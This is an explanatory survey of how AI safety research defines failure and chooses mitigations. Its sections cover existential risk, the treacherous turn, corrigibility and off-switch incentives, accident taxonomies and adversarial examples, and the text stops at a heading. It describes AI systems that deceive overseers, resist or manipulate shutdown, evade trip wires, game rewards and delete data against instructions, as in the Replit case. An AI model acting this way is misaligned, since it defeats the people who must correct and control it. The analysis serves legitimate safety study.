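# How AI safety papers define failure, and how the definition shapes the mitigations they recommend

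## Four ways to define failure and three ways to respond

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its papers usually name a failure to avoid and recommend a mitigation, meaning any measure that makes the failure less likely or less harmful. But they define failure in different ways. Some mean a single disaster that kills many people. Others mean the percentage of test questions on which a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, an irreversible situation, or the loss of human control over an AI system. The definition matters because a measure that works well against one kind of failure can have no effect on another.

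Much of AI safety's vocabulary comes from safety engineering, which aerospace engineers began to develop in the 1950s for military aircraft and missiles. Safety engineers have argued about what the basic terms mean ever since.

### Failure, error and accident

Several AI papers borrow definitions from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) use an earlier version of that definition and distinguish a failure, which is an event, from an error, which is a static condition that may lead to a failure.

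A 1999 satellite launch that Leveson analyses at length shows the difference. Someone preparing the flight software for a Titan rocket's upper stage typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Reviews and independent checks missed the error, and nobody understood the signs of it that appeared during the countdown. In flight, the wrong number wiped out the data on the vehicle's roll, the upper stage tumbled, and an $800 million satellite ended up in a useless orbit. The measurement software worked as designed with the number it had.

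A serious loss can occur even when the parts work as specified. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events with an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A system can therefore be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced stray signals, as engineers knew it would. The onboard software, following its requirements, read the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines too early, and the spacecraft crashed. Similarly, a chemical plant can make its product reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. A machine that shuts itself down at the slightest sign of trouble is unreliable but may be very safe.

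Making failures less frequent sometimes conflicts with making them less harmful. A stronger pressure tank will burst less often, but it will burst at a higher pressure and may do more damage. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether the goal is fewer bursts or less damage.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for predictive accuracy.) They argue that good results on benchmarks for fairness, alignment or resistance to altered inputs describe a component, and that the safety of a deployed system also depends on the people, incentives and organisations around the model. In one of their cases, American health providers used a model to pick out patients for extra care. The model used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions so, without any malfunction, the model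 underestimated how ill they were.

Safety engineers therefore direct much of their work at hazards. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, two aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow are a hazard, and a collision between them is an accident. She calls a hazard that passes without loss an incident. This is close to a near miss, which is an event that could foreseeably have become a failure but did not.

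### The four definitions

Most of what AI safety authors mean by failure falls under one of four headings. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure as | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic event | A single occurrence whose harm passes a stated size, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money | An AI system that runs a power grid causes a blackout that kills more than 100 people |
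| Failure rate | The share of inputs, actions or attempts on which a system does something that counts as bad | A chatbot gives dangerous instructions in 3 of every 1,000 test conversations |
| Unrecoverable state | A condition from which nobody can restore the earlier situation, or the ability to correct course | An AI agent erases the only copy of a country's land register |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system | An agent has copied itself to outside computers, and its operator's stop command has no effect |

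The four definitions describe different kinds of thing, which is why people arguing about failure tend to address different questions. A catastrophe happens at a particular moment, while a rate is measured over many moments. An unrecoverable state is a lasting condition. Loss of control is a relation between people and a machine, and it can exist before anyone is harmed. Authors also disagree about whether it still counts as loss of control if people later regain control, and systems engineers have tried to settle this with their own analyses.

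The definitions overlap but are not the same. A huge financial crash might pass any threshold for a catastrophe and still be over in two years, while the loss of one family's photographs is permanent but small. Human extinction, which worries many authors in the field, would be both catastrophic and unrecoverable, so people thinking about extinction can easily confuse the two definitions.

Kroll and colleagues would object to part of the list. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, because such questions distract from how risk arises among the parts of real systems. This is a fair criticism of how some authors imagine the causes of a disaster, but it has less force against the definitions themselves. Safety engineering begins by naming the losses that people refuse to accept, and the method allows those losses to be very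 large.

### Prevention, detection and recovery

Mitigations differ in when they act. Prevention keeps a failure from happening. For example, a company gives its agent no permission to delete files. Detection notices a failure, or its approach, soon enough for someone to act, as when a monitoring program flags an odd series of payments and holds them for human review. Recovery stops, limits or repairs the harm once a failure has begun, as when staff restore deleted files from a backup. The words "soon enough" matter because signs of the wrong number were visible before the 1999 launch but did no good.

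Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, prefer to remove hazards at the source, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or fitting interlocks, devices that block an action until conditions are safe. They are wary of simply adding protective equipment. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Their example of recovery is the lifeboat, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every cause of sinking. Recovery is therefore attractive for systems that nobody fully understands, but it does not save the system itself.

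The category a measure belongs to can change with the definition of failure. In the backup example, restoring the files is recovery if the failure is the deletion, but the backup is prevention if the failure is an unrecoverable state, because it keeps the deletion from becoming permanent. Two authors may therefore recommend the same backup and appear to disagree about whether recovery is good enough.

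Two related terms, robustness and resilience, describe the system. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), which compares three research fields partly by their idea of failure, uses robustness for how likely a system is to fail and resiliency for whether it can fail safely. *Position* (2025), which argues for AI systems that improve under stress, describes resilience as the ability to return to a prior state after a shock. Prevention mostly makes a system more robust, while recovery mostly makes it more resilient.

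A system can be robust without being resilient, and the reverse. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found both cases in groups of programs that learn by trial and error to act together. Some recovered well from a disturbed starting position but failed under constant noise, while others coped with the noise but could not recover from an unfamiliar starting point. *Resilient Control* (2020) also proves that robustness and resilience optimise different objectives in the mathematics of automatic control, and adds that many applications may need both.

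*Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (2022) proposes robust design for frequent disturbances and resilient mechanisms for rare ones that would cost too much to withstand. This division is sensible for a factory or a power network, but it works only if the system can recover. If a rare event leads to an unrecoverable state, only prevention, or detection early enough to serve as prevention, will help. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), adds that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient, as the Mars lander also showed.

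### What a definition has to settle

Operationalising an idea means turning it into something people can observe, count or test. For "failure", this requires deciding what to count, how bad it must be, over what period, who judges, and whether it matters if the harm is reversible. Papers often state two or three of these and leave readers to infer the rest.

What a definition of failure covers depends partly on where the system's boundary is drawn. Leveson would have the designers of a chemical plant treat the release of chemicals as their hazard, because they cannot control the wind or where people build houses. A town planner would set the boundary further out. The list of losses can also be short or long. According to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), the industrial standard IEC 61508 covers injury and damage to health, property or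 the environment. For a probe to an icy moon, Leveson cites a list that also includes corrupted scientific data and harm to any organisms living there.

Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 developers who build software on top of existing AI models, surveyed 86 and examined 874 reported incidents. They defined AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that results in immediate technical harm, deliberately excluding existential risk. This definition suits the developers they studied, who can do something about a leaking or biased product. It also leads to their recommendations, which are better documentation from model makers and checklists for developers. The paper offers no guidance on catastrophes, but that omission is not evidence that they are unlikely.

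Severity needs a scale. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents and separated how often an agent broke a rule from how bad the breach was. They gave a breach a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

An agent that commits low-severity breaches on 40% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9, the same as one that commits high-severity breaches on 10% of them. Few customers would consider the two equivalent. The score is still more informative than a bare count of breaches. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall average so that good scores elsewhere cannot hide a rare, severe failure.

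A count of failures is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Dulac and colleagues criticise a definition of "high reliability" that counts every occasion on which an organisation could have had a disaster and did not. A hazardous operation could fail at any second, so almost any organisation would meet that definition. They want accident rates for a particular activity over a common span of operation. The American aviation regulator has a target of this kind, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that complex, tightly connected systems will inevitably have accidents, also lacks a period. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) relay the objection that inevitability is of no practical interest if the accident is likely to happen long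 after the system has gone out of use.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how a judge's errors can distort the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed under a stated rule. In a constructed example, two systems each actually fail half the time, and an automatic judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, the measured rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other. The number of tries matters even more. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Both figures are correct, so neither is very informative without the number of tries.

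Reversibility is the easiest item to leave out, perhaps because it often depends on something other than the AI system. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A deletion like that can be reversed only if a usable copy of the data exists elsewhere.

### One agent, three measures

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. An AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year for a company. On average, one action in 100,000 is harmful, or 10 a year. Of the harmful actions, 1% are irreversible. The company could in principle repair the rest, but currently repairs none. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible harm in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

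The company can afford one of three measures. Measure A halves the number of harmful actions of every kind, for example through better training. Measure B repairs 90% of the repairable harm. Measure C blocks 90% of the irreversible actions and does nothing else.

| | Harmful actions a year | Harms that last | Yearly chance of an irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10 | 10 | 9.5% |
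| A: halve all harmful actions | 5 | 5 | 4.9% |
| B: repair 90% of repairable harm | 10 | 1.09 | 9.5% |
| C: block 90% of irreversible actions | 9.91 | 9.91 | 1.0% |

If failure means the rate of harmful actions, Measure A is the best choice. If it means the rate of harm left after repairs, Measure B is by far the best. If it means an unrecoverable state, Measure C is clearly the best, although its effect would barely show in a test of the rate of harmful actions, with 9.91 instead of 10. Detection has no row of its own, but the company needs it for two of the three measures, because staff cannot repair harm they have not noticed and a filter cannot block an irreversible action without recognising it.

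Defining failure as a catastrophic event would also require knowing the size of each harm. If the irreversible harms are also the large ones, Measure C is again the best, but if the largest harm is a week-long outage that engineers can eventually repair, Measure C does nothing about it.

The results also depend on the period and the assumption that harms are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one irreversible harm is about 63% with no measure and 9.5% with Measure C, so the best protection in the table lowers the ten-year risk to the one-year risk with no measure. If irreversible harms instead came ten at a time, from a fault that many copies of the agent share, the average with no measure would still be 0.1 a year, but the yearly chance of any such harm would drop to about 1%, and a year with any harm would bring ten. Kroll and colleagues warn about such calculations in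 real systems, where analysts multiply small failure probabilities for separate components and get a false sense of control.

These figures don't show whether the company could still stop the agent. Two agents might have the same figures even though one obeys a stop command and the other has locked its operators out. Under a loss-of-control definition, the second agent has already failed, even if it does no harm all year.

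## 2002–2015: a catastrophe that cannot be undone

Early writing on the dangers of advanced AI mostly treated failure as a single event that would end human history or spoil it for good. Because nobody could repair the damage, this work focused almost entirely on prevention.

### Existential risk

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. A risk is endurable if people can repair the damage or cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects. A stolen car is an endurable loss for one person, while genocide can be terminal for a whole people. An existential risk is terminal for everyone, meaning its outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard even a Nazi-style empire that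 lasted ten years would be endurable, though Bostrom adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

In one of his examples, people give badly chosen goals to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

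Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in a journal in 2013) refines the definition to refer to humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, a technologically mature but irremediably flawed future, and a good future that is later ruined. None of these has to happen quickly, and the 2002 paper already included gradual decline in a category it calls "whimpers". *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that even a focus on discrete causes is too narrow, because ordinary social weaknesses can combine to produce the same outcome. Although these authors usually pictured a sudden disaster, the definition describes a lasting condition that people could also reach slowly.

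Bostrom argues against relying on trial and error to deal with existential disasters. People learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and wars by living through many of them, limiting the damage and doing better the next time. With an existential disaster, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." This is true almost by definition of the disaster itself, but less obviously true of whatever comes before it. Bostrom says that governments cannot wait for a visible demonstration of the danger because the demonstration "might itself be the end". However, it might also be a smaller accident that frightens everyone into acting.

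Bostrom's rule for setting priorities, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He argues that if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The calculation depends on counting possible future people as fully as living ones, an assumption he states openly. It also depends on someone being able to tell when a policy has lowered the risk by so little. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, but taken literally, it means a blackout that kills a hundred people matters only to the extent that it changes the chance of an existential catastrophe.

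Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends more research, international cooperation and, as a last resort, pre-emptive force against countries that go ahead with a technology likely to destroy everyone. It also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Later authors who shared his definition argued for delaying superintelligence.

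### From no second chance to solving the problem first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this reasoning to AI in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He begins with how hard it is to know what a system has learned. In a story that he warns may be apocryphal, army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed their tests on new photographs but failed the Pentagon's, because the researchers had photographed tanks only on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

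Suppose developers train an AI to value human happiness by rewarding it for smiling faces. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things people like, so the training seems to work. Once it has enough power, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. The AI need not deceive anyone for this to happen, because it follows the same rule throughout as its circumstances change.

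During development, the programmers are cleverer than the AI and can rewrite its code without its consent. If they discover a mistake only after the AI has become cleverer than they are, it may resist correction and "probably win". Yudkowsky thinks this change could come suddenly, because an AI that improves its own intelligence also becomes better at improving it. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Physicists added material slowly, but once each fission caused slightly more than one further fission on average (1.0006), the reaction doubled every two minutes. He infers that researchers must know how to build a safe AI before they build a powerful one, and that their method cannot depend on being able to monitor or overrule it. He admits that he assumes big jumps partly out of caution.

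Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds deception. An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it, and to act on its goals only when they no longer could. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) presents it as his answer to critics who point out that programmers test their designs in safe environments before release. Bostrom also imagines an AI that accepts termination because the engineers who study it will draw the wrong lesson and trust its successor too much, so a failure that people survive would leave them worse informed than before.

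Some sceptics accepted this part of the argument. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky's premise that such a system would show no sign of its real aims until it was nearly certain to win.

Bostrom divides the possible safeguards into limits on what the AI can do and methods for choosing its goals. He expects limits to hold only for a while against an AI much smarter than the people controlling it, so its goals have to be right in advance. "We may only ever get one shot at this," he says, as quoted by the Oxford Martin School.

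The definition of existential risk implies only that nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's conclusion that there is only a single try also requires that an AI with bad goals pass its tests, that people be unable to stop it once it has enough power, and that the change come before anyone notices and reacts. These are predictions about machines and institutions, and they could be wrong even if the definition is good.

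### Corrigibility

Some recovery was still possible before the point of no return. A mistake in an AI's goals need not be final if the AI lets its developers change them or switch it off. Like the backup in the earlier example, the off switch counts as recovery if the failure is misbehaviour, but as prevention if the failure is an unrecoverable state.

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the first technical report on this idea, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which a workshop published the following January. The report defines an AI as corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. The AI must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new systems it creates must be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues considered an inability to build corrigible agents reason enough to abandon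 a project.

The difficulty is that an agent usually achieves its goal less well if someone turns it off. The paper studies a simple case in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. Soares and colleagues want a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the agent tries to maximise, that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
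2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

Simply giving the agent points for shutting down does not work. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent expects 7 points. If deceiving them lowers that chance to 10% but reduces the value of its normal work to 9 points, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent gains by provoking them into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. In this example, 10 points for shutting down would remove both incentives.

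In a real task the right number would keep changing, so the paper examines a method called utility indifference, which adjusts it automatically. After a press, the agent receives

shutdown score + (expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score with a press).

The agent then always expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything to change the odds. But this breaks the fourth condition. If the agent is writing software for construction machinery, it won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machinery obey a stop command, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

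The agent also has a reason to manage the news, by having the button pressed whenever the news is bad. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so its expected score without a press rises to 10. The adjustment then gives it 10 after a press as well, so the agent builds the arm, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

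Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five conditions. They doubted that penalties for deception would help, since the agent would still look for forms of manipulation that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They also pointed out that shutting down is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping at once might endanger people nearby, but making the site safe could take days.

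A later paper, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024), proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If the AI escaped human control and reached its off button, it would press the button and stop, so the goal would work as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, a problem Goldstein considers less serious than they did.

### When an agent leaves its off switch alone

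*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a different kind of agent, a robot that tries to maximise the human's utility but does not know exactly what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a human who always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan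 could be either good or bad.

Uncertainty is necessary for this result unless the human is perfectly rational, but it is not sufficient, because the human's decision must also carry information about whether the plan is good. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if the human errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot becomes 99% sure that its plan is good, the limit falls to 1%. In this simple case, the robot defers only while it considers the human less likely to be wrong than itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

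This behaviour is reasonable for a car but uncomfortable as a protection against superintelligence, because the incentive weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and a confident AI can be mistaken. Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent with uncertain goals may still resist changes to the rule by which it learns what people want. If the rule is to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, the agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and prevent its programmers from stopping it as it drugs people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the robot's action as a random draw from a probability distribution. For a real system, someone would have to supply that distribution. If it leaves out the possibility that the plan is harmful, the robot gains nothing by waiting for the human, and loses by waiting if the human is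 fallible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. They also found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a more confident robot.

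### Is there only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the central difficulty is that engineers can study an AI and correct mistakes while it is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods they develop then have to work on the first attempt once it is strong enough to do so. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually cannot repair after launch.

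They recommend an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. Advanced chips would have to be kept where inspectors can monitor them, and keeping even nine of the best 2024 chips in a private garage would be illegal. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. This resembles the last resort in Bostrom's 2002 paper, but applied to a technology he had wanted developed early. The case for a halt also depends on the premise that nobody will learn to make a superintelligence safe before someone builds one. A halt that never ended could itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which includes permanent stagnation.

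Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about speed. In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, he guessed that one to five years would pass between AI doubling human productivity and AI making human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. A few years would give people time to see AI systems fail and to change how they build them. But Christiano also said of alignment that "you kind of don't get a lot of tries". Once people have handed most work and most armies to AI systems, those systems could prevent anyone from taking back control.

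The treacherous turn could also prevent early warnings. An AI clever enough to hide its aims perfectly would give no warning, but a weaker one might try to hide them and get caught. The optimists' argument depends on such failed attempts coming first, and on developers responding by fixing the cause instead of training away the visible signs. For Yudkowsky's side to be right, either the period of failed attempts must be very short or people must fail to use it to fix the problem.

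Another reply is that failures vary in severity. Christiano told Filan that he does not draw a sharp line around existential catastrophe and thinks about the fraction of humanity's potential that people stand to lose. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse, but this figure is an average over futures in which alignment succeeds and futures in which it fails. He put the loss from the worst failure close to 100%, so the average is poor evidence that typical failures would be moderate. Failures that people have already survived, such as the Replit assistant's deletion of a database, are better evidence. These cases help only if small failures share causes with the large one.

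In a 2022 essay replying to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that could be fatal, but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier attempts. The space probe comparison supports both of them, because engineers learn a great deal on the ground and still lose spacecraft to faults that appear only in flight. But engineers could build another probe after the Mars Polar Lander crashed, whereas nobody could try again after a fatal alignment failure.

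A hypothetical calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an AI design has ten flaws, any of which would be fatal in a superintelligence, and each trial with a weaker system has a 50% chance of exposing each flaw so that engineers can fix it. The chance that no flaw remains is (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or about 73%, after five trials and 99% after ten. But if even one of the ten appears only in a system strong enough to resist correction, the chance is zero after any number of trials. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on there being at least one such flaw, while their critics' argument depends on there being none, or on engineers being able to find it before the system misbehaves, such as by examining its internal workings. More trials in the real world would expose more of the ordinary flaws, but each trial also risks being the fatal one. This conflict became a practical problem in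 2025 and 2026.

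## 2014–2020: accidents, error rates and states an agent cannot leave

Between 2014 and 2020, many machine-learning researchers studied failures that, unlike an existential catastrophe, they could reproduce in existing systems. They defined failure in different ways, and each definition led to its own kind of fix. Some worked on accidents, in which a system does harm that its designer did not intend. Others measured how often small hostile changes to an input cause errors, or tried to keep agents out of states they could not leave.

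### Accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from the poor design of real AI systems. It argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which tend to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It presents five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

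| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Subtract points for changing the surroundings |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Plant a flaw that it should not exploit, and stop it if it does |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because nobody can check every item | Combine a few careful human evaluations with many cheaper signals |
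| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Let it explore in simulation, or only where someone can still rescue it |
| Distributional shift | Use factory-strength chemicals in an office | Have it recognise unfamiliar situations, then act cautiously or ask |

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the robot the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the objective is right but impractical to check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even when the objective is right, because the robot has not learned enough about its surroundings.

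The definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets no minimum amount of harm and does not depend on whether the damage can be undone. It covers both a robot that washes an office pet with soap and an agent that overloads a power grid. Because the definition rests on the gap between what the designer wanted and what the system did, most of the proposed fixes try to prevent that gap during design and training. One proposal, the trip wire, is a method of detection, a flaw planted to expose an agent that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warn that a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. They give little space to recovery, perhaps because it was often easy at the time. For example, a company whose advertising system had learned the wrong behaviour could correct it and lose only some revenue.

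One proposal is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot will then also try to stop other people from changing the room. Another is to penalise the agent's influence, measured as empowerment, or how precisely its actions determine what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, since it can only press the button or leave it alone. An agent penalised for empowerment might also destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

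A designer's intentions are difficult to measure, so researchers built small artificial worlds with two scores. The agent sees its reward, while a hidden performance score measures how well it did what the designer wanted. An accident shows up as a high reward with low performance. Leike and colleagues introduced this method in 2017, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used it the following year. The method requires someone to know in advance everything that matters in the world, which is easy for a grid with one vase but hard for an office.

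### Drivers, managers and hospitals

Under the accident definition, the fault lies in the system's design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which dates from a 2020 workshop, compared three of the five problems with real cases and found that the official explanations gave causes other than the system's design.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator in the car was looking at a phone. Uber had a second level of human oversight, because managers could review the operators' behavior, but according to US accident investigators they "rarely did so". According to Raji and Dobbe, the investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

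Two years earlier, in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky, and the driver died. Soares and Hadfield-Menell, with their colleagues, had asked whether a machine would let people switch it off. The Tesla would have let its driver override it at any time, but he had come to rely on the system and did not react.

In both crashes the software also failed at the technical task, and a car that had recognised the obstacle would probably have stopped, so the five problems are relevant to these deaths. But Uber's managers ignored the monitoring system they already had, and a better one would not have helped if they had ignored it too. Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to match the list, so their paper cannot show how often organisations are mainly to blame. It does show that a fix can work as designed and still not prevent the accident.

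Their other cases involve harms that the definition leaves out. Netflix released its customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and some customers sued over the loss of privacy. The company made a decision that benefited it and harmed other people, and no agent did anything unexpected. Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident excludes harms that a company foresees and accepts.

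A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson system, which learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law barred it from using patient records. When regulators approved a dramatically effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks may be unsuitable for machine learning. Researchers looking for a better algorithm will seldom propose preventing failures by not using machine learning for such tasks.

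Safety researchers have not settled this argument. Dobbe (2025) made a similar complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report. In 2026 Kroll and colleagues recommended senior safety posts, records that let others trace decisions, honest self-criticism after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan. These measures act on the organisation, and they are harder to test than a robot in a grid because researchers cannot repeatedly run the same company with and without them.

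### Small changes that fool a classifier

An error rate is much easier to measure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" to a picture could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. An input designed to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that researchers had begun to design resistant models, but that nobody had yet made one that kept the best accuracy on ordinary pictures.

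Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned resistance into a goal for training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, choosing from a set S of permitted changes. For example, S might let the attacker alter every pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all the labelled pictures the model might be given. The attacker picks the change that maximizes the loss, and the trainer picks the parameters that minimize the resulting average.

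Suppose a model's loss on a picture of a cat is 0.1, but the worst permitted change to the picture would raise the loss to 4. Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.1, while adversarial training uses the loss of 4 and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

If the loss were close to zero for every permitted change, no permitted attack could succeed. A trainer cannot try every change, so Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst one by taking small steps within S in whatever direction raised the loss. When they restarted the search 100,000 times on a single picture, the largest losses they found were similar, and they concluded that other attacks using the same kind of information would do little better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their best model classified 46% of the attacked pictures correctly.

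That figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack, because a better attack can only lower it. Other researchers often found better attacks. Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed in a few papers that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

### What a certificate covers

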